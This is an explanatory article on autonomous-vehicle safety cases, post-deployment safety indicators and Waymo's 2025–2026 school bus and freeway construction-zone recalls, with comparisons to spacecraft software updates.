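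California has gone further than the federal government. Under rules approved on 28 April 2026, applicants must submit a structured safety case, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Light vehicles must also complete at least 100,000 test miles before driverless commercial service, and heavy ones a million, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The car in the worked example meets one novel hazard every 100,000 miles on average, so it has a 37 percent chance of meeting none in 100,000 test miles. The required testing can expose common faults, but the safety case has to deal with most of the rare ones.

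China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. It applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative at the UN said the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detail. For example, if the person in a level 3 car fails to take over, the car should aim to stop at the roadside, but it may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Cruise's software also preferred the roadside, so a manufacturer would need to show that its car can detect when moving there is dangerous.

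### The problem of confirmation bias

A company writes a safety case to show that its product is safe, and people trying to show something tend to notice the evidence that supports it. Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, raised this objection in a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She argues that engineers find more problems when they try to show that a system is unsafe.

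One of her examples is a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that those involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. The contractor had left more than 40 percent of the listed hazards open. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them shorter and renamed "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

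The Nimrod's safety case failed in the way Leveson describes, but other methods can suffer from the same bias, since an analyst who believes a car is safe can also stop a hazard analysis too early. Defenders of safety cases have proposed three ways to reduce this bias.

Engineers can write their doubts into the safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds on Assurance 2.0, a method in which the writers of a case record possible reasons why a claim is false, called defeaters. Suppose the claim is that a robotaxi's detector flags 90 percent of unfamiliar hazards from 50 metres away. One defeater is that the test objects were already in the training data of the detector's pretrained model, which engineers can check by testing it on newly built objects. Another is that the tests took place in daylight. If a night test gives only 70 percent, the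 claim is false and the company has to improve the detector or slow the car after dark. A third is that floodwater does not resemble any of the test objects. If engineers cannot test the detector on floodwater, the doubt should remain in the case, where an assessor can see it.

Subjective logic is a way to put a number on such doubt. It divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. After r successful tests and s failures, a common rule is

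belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

In subjective logic, eight successes and no failures give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2, while 98 successes reduce the uncertainty to 0.02. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses this logic to revise confidence while a system operates. But 98 daylight tests would give the same low uncertainty as 98 varied ones, so the figure's reliability depends on which tests were chosen.

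Recording doubts takes time, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* proposes automating some of the work, including the search for defeaters. That could help if the software finds doubts that the engineers missed. But the software can also generate arguments, which might make it easier to write a convincing case for an unsafe car.

Independent assessors have less reason than the developer to want a safety case to succeed. Consumer Reports (2026) urged NHTSA to require independent assessment so that safety cases do not become "unreviewed self-attestations". The agency could evaluate the claims itself or require outside experts to do so. At a hearing on the draft SELF DRIVE Act, a safety advocate objected that companies would not routinely have to submit their safety cases to the government, according to Smart Cities Dive. Outside assessors can still miss a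 problem if the company pays them or selects the evidence they see. They should be able to choose some of the tests, including tests with objects the developers have not seen.

A company can also make its claims measurable. No single observation can contradict the claim that a car is "free from unreasonable risk". Consumer Reports similarly considers comparison with a competent and careful human driver insufficient without objective criteria. The 90 percent detection claim is better in this respect because a test can prove it wrong. A company could still choose an easy target or change it after seeing the results, so it should fix the target and test conditions beforehand. If it keeps measuring detection in service, it can use the target as a safety performance indicator to see when the claim is no longer true.

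## Keeping the safety case valid after deployment

A safety case describes a car, its software and its surroundings as they were when the company wrote it. Then the company releases new software, road crews close lanes, and school buses return after the summer. Staff have to keep comparing the safety case's claims with what the cars do, and change the car, its operating limits or the claim when the two no longer match.

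### From a warning to a checked repair

Suppose a robotaxi drives between two cones into a lane that a road crew has closed. Its operator then has eight things to do:

1. **Monitor.** Staff learn of the event from the car's recordings, a remote helper or a complaint from the road crew.
2. **Triage.** They judge how badly it could have ended and how many other cars could do the same. An entry into an empty lane is still serious if workers were there an hour earlier.
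3. **Restrict operation.** Dispatchers keep the fleet away from roadworks, or off that type of road, until engineers know more.
4. **Find the cause.** Engineers replay the recording in a simulator and examine what the software detected, predicted and decided.
5. **Repair.** They change the software, the map or the operating rules.
6. **Test.** They run the new version on the original event, on variations of it and on the old tests, because a repair can break something else.
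7. **Release.** A few cars get the update first, then the rest.
8. **Check that the repair worked.** Staff count similar events after the release, including any with the same result but a different cause.

A restriction can take effect within hours, while a repair may take weeks. If staff skip the last step, they know only that every car has the update.

### Two safety performance indicators

A few bad events may be chance, or they may show that a claim in the safety case is false. A safety performance indicator sets the dividing line beforehand. Here are two for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, with invented numbers:

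| | School buses | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Cars move off too early at no more than 1 in 10,000 stops for a school bus | Cars enter closed lanes no more than once per 10 million freeway miles |
| Exposure | 60,000 stops in ten school days | 5 million freeway miles a month |
| Events expected if the claim is only just true | 6 | 0.5 |
| Threshold | 12 in ten school days | 3 in a month |
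| Chance of reaching the threshold if the claim is only just true | 2% | 1.4% |

The last row comes from the Poisson formula. If μ is the expected number of events, the chance of exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!.

For closed lanes, the chances of zero, one and two entries are 60.7, 30.3 and 7.6 percent, which leaves 1.4 percent for three or more.

The formula assumes that entries are independent. If the same cones misled three cars in a row, the entries would not be independent, but they would cross the threshold in one night. The alarm would still be useful, because the closure could mislead many more cars.

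Staff should start investigating before the threshold is reached. If one car drives past a bus while children are getting off, they should look into it that day. Once the threshold is reached, they must treat the claim as false and restrict the fleet, even if they have not found the cause.

An indicator also has to count events that the car did not detect. For example, a car that fails to recognise a closed lane will not record that it entered one. To find such events, the operator could compare its cars' routes with road agencies' closure notices and ask school districts for school bus recordings. According to the NTSB, the bus in the Austin case had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms.

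### The school bus recall

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up vehicles that have priority, including school buses. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

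This explanation comes from Waymo's own filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The filing also supplies most of the early dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release, which Waymo deploys broadly in mid-September |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on too early |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
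| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out an update ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The update reaches all 3,067 affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin passes a bus after a remote helper's wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 |

Waymo finished the update eight weeks after the first known event. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. But some events were alarming. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped, then drove around the front of a bus near the children getting off and continued past the stop arm on the other side.

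Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. The company refused because it considered the update sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, quotes Waymo as saying that the update had "meaningfully improved performance". Waymo had strong reasons to expect an improvement, since its engineers had identified and removed a specific fault, but it had much less evidence that no other fault would lead to the same result.

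Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update. In a 2026 query covering 2,895 vehicles, NHTSA is investigating whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district has documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more.

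Even with that majority, the update may have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose NHTSA had counted 25 incidents, ten in the two months before the update was complete and 15 in the next six school months. Most would have come after the update, but the monthly number would have halved. Waymo's mileage was also growing, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA's filing marks the totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

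Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but weak evidence, because citations miss some violations. The first event in Waymo's recall filing, for example, led to no citation. Most American schools also close for about ten weeks in summer, when there are few school buses to pass.

In the January case in Austin, the remote helper gave a wrong answer that a change to the software's priorities could not have corrected, which suggests one reason the update may not have been enough. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause of this and similar events, including one that involved a bus on a special-needs route two days later.

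### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks began with six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones that road agencies had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

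On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to Waymo, the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The filing does not break down the seven events by cause.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars. It told ABC13 Houston (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026) that it had found "an area of improvement" around freeway construction and that service on ordinary streets would continue. It began installing new software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

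The update was supposed to help cars recognise construction zones and prioritise them over other hazards. It also made a car slow down if it detected that it might already be inside one. Slowing down helps when the first two changes fail, because a car at 25 mph endangers workers less than one at 65. Waymo also improved how its cars handled planned closures and gave its remote helpers more ways to assist a car inside a zone.

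*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports eight more events in which cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, citing a later recall filing. On 6 November, Waymo changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered a closed section on 9 November.

California's DMV gave a slightly different account, in which three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). These may have been among the first eight. But if they were the three that Waymo dates to 9 November, whether they entered before or after the latest software change depends on which date is correct.

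In another incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. It drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November. The order restricts both the commercial permit and driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Paoletto reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions.

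Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It also paused freeway driving elsewhere. Its cars had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). This was its second halt on California freeways in a year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

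On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reported on 30 November that the company still had no final repair, so it was keeping the cars off freeways.

The autumn events show that the June update did not solve the whole problem. Judging whether it reduced the rate of such events would require knowing how many closures the cars passed, or at least how many freeway miles they drove. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November one includes the sixth generation, so some of the later events may have involved cars that never needed the June update.

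### Police hand signals

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for hand signals.

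A human driver who has seen an officer hold up a hand will normally keep waiting when a truck briefly hides the officer. Software can do the same if it stores the instruction and requires a new signal before the car moves. It also needs a rule for when the officer has left, or the car might wait indefinitely.

Waymo completed this update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The school bus recall also came after the update. When an ordinary car is recalled, the manufacturer usually asks owners to bring it in for a repair. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall may instead formally record a defect that the company believes it has already corrected, or one it cannot yet correct, as with the closed lanes.

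### Four causes that need different repairs

The recalls involve four kinds of cause:

| Cause | Waymo case | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not recognise the hazard | Cars drive past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Better detection, or closure notices from road agencies |
| The car gives the wrong thing priority | Cars leave a stopped bus to avoid blocking it | A fixed order of priorities |
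| An update introduces a fault | New predictions make cars think they are in the bus's way | Correct or withdraw the update, and test how old rules behave with it |
| The repair is too narrow | Possibly the closed-lane events after June | Wider tests, and restrictions until they succeed |

Waymo's software had the rule about not blocking buses before August 2025, but the rule did not produce this behaviour until the new predictions made it apply in the wrong place. Waymo's repair gave staying put for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of its way, which should also help if a future release makes the same wrong prediction.

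Engineers can tell the causes apart by replaying a recording several times and changing one thing each time. If the previous release waits for the bus and the new one does not, the update is at least part of the cause. If the new release waits after engineers correct its prediction by hand, the fault is in the prediction or in a rule that relies on it. For a closed lane, they can mark the construction zone in the software's picture of the road. If the car still enters the lane, its priorities are wrong; if it now stays out, it had failed to recognise the zone.

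The dates in the filings also suggest how old each fault was. The school bus recall covers software released over 11 weeks in 2025, which fits a fault introduced by one update. The freeway recall in June goes back to March 2022, so that weakness was probably much older.

Engineers find it harder to tell beforehand whether a repair is too narrow. They can test it by moving the cones further apart, removing the warning sign, adding rain or putting a police car in the gap. If the car fails many of these variations, the repair covers only the original scene. A repair can also be too broad. A car that treats every cone as the edge of a closed lane might brake on a freeway because a cone has fallen off a truck, and the vehicle behind might hit it.

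### What regulators can do after deployment

Most of NHTSA's influence over robotaxis comes after deployment. It can open an investigation, demand information, or open a recall query to examine whether a recall repair was adequate. Bot Mutiny explains that a recall query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but is not itself a finding that the repair failed.

The agency can also reject an incomplete answer. After the flood recall, NHTSA required Waymo to amend its report because the report described only an interim remedy. For the June freeway recall, NHTSA's letter recorded the freeway restriction as an interim measure and committed Waymo to repairing the software for free, although Waymo owns all the cars.

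California's DMV has a more direct power, because Waymo needs its permits. The DMV restricted those permits two days after the last known closed-lane events, while NHTSA opened its school bus query almost a year after the update it is examining. But the two agencies had different questions to answer. The DMV needed evidence that cars were still entering construction zones, while NHTSA has to find out whether a particular repair worked.

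The NTSB investigates causes and makes recommendations, but it cannot order a company to follow them. The Austin school district issued $300 tickets. One for each of the 19 violations would have cost Waymo $5,700, which is unlikely to influence a large company much. Restricting where Waymo's cars can earn money gives the company a stronger reason to act.

Waymo calls its November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and points to its low crash rate. An overall crash rate does not show whether a particular repair worked. The DMV was also concerned about crashes that had not yet happened, since a construction crew has little protection if a car enters the crew's lane at speed.

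### One mistake in thousands of cars

Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. NHTSA used this reasoning when it opened its first school bus investigation based on a single event. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency considered similar earlier incidents highly likely.

Suppose a road crew sets out cones in an unusual pattern that misleads every robotaxi in a fleet. If one of these cars arrives every ten minutes through an eight-hour night, 48 enter the closed lane. Only three enter if staff notice the first entry and close that road to the fleet within 25 minutes. A quick local closure might also have prevented some of the five entries in Phoenix on one day and the seven in the Bay Area on another, although Waymo has not given the times or exact places.

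An operator can also correct a whole fleet quickly. Waymo took 12 days to update more than 3,000 cars after the school bus fault, which is faster than any authority could change the habits of 3,000 human drivers.

The same connection can spread a new fault just as quickly, so companies release updates in stages. Suppose an update makes cars leave a school bus too early at one stop in 1,000, and each car stops for two buses a day. The size and length of the first stage then decide whether anyone finds the fault:

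| First stage | Stops for a school bus | Chance of at least one early departure | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cars for 5 school days | 300 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 150 cars for 10 school days | 3,000 | 95% | 3 |
| All 3,000 cars for 10 school days | 60,000 | Practically certain | 60 |

The smallest trial would probably not reveal the fault, but the middle one probably would, with a twentieth as many violations as a full release. Even the middle trial helps only if it runs while schools are open and someone recognises an early departure. Waymo's August 2025 release reached most of its fleet about four weeks after its release date, before the first known school bus event.

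The fleet can also help confirm a repair. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 stops without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 stop in 10,000 goes wrong. The 3,000 cars together would make that many stops in five school days, while a single car would need 15,000 school days, or more than 80 years.

### Updating a distant spacecraft

Most spacecraft have no fleet on which to try an update. Engineers usually test the update on a ground copy of the spacecraft's computer, send it by radio and keep the old version in memory in case the new one fails. They can confirm that it works in space only by running it on the spacecraft itself.

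Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, began sending unreadable data in November 2023. Engineers traced the fault to a memory chip that held part of the spacecraft's software. No single free space in memory was large enough for the missing code, so they divided it into pieces, stored these in different places and changed the code so that the pieces still worked together. They sent the first piece on 18 April 2024 but, because a signal took about 22.5 hours each way, did not learn that it had worked until 20 April.

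A bad update to a spacecraft may cut off the radio link that engineers need to correct it, whereas a robotaxi company can keep its cars in the depot and send a technician. NASA's review of the loss of Mars Global Surveyor found that in June 2006 engineers had written an antenna-pointing correction to the wrong memory address, and nobody noticed for five months. In November, the error contributed to the spacecraft entering a safe mode that overheated a battery. It also contributed to the loss of contact, so engineers could not send commands to turn the battery away from the Sun.
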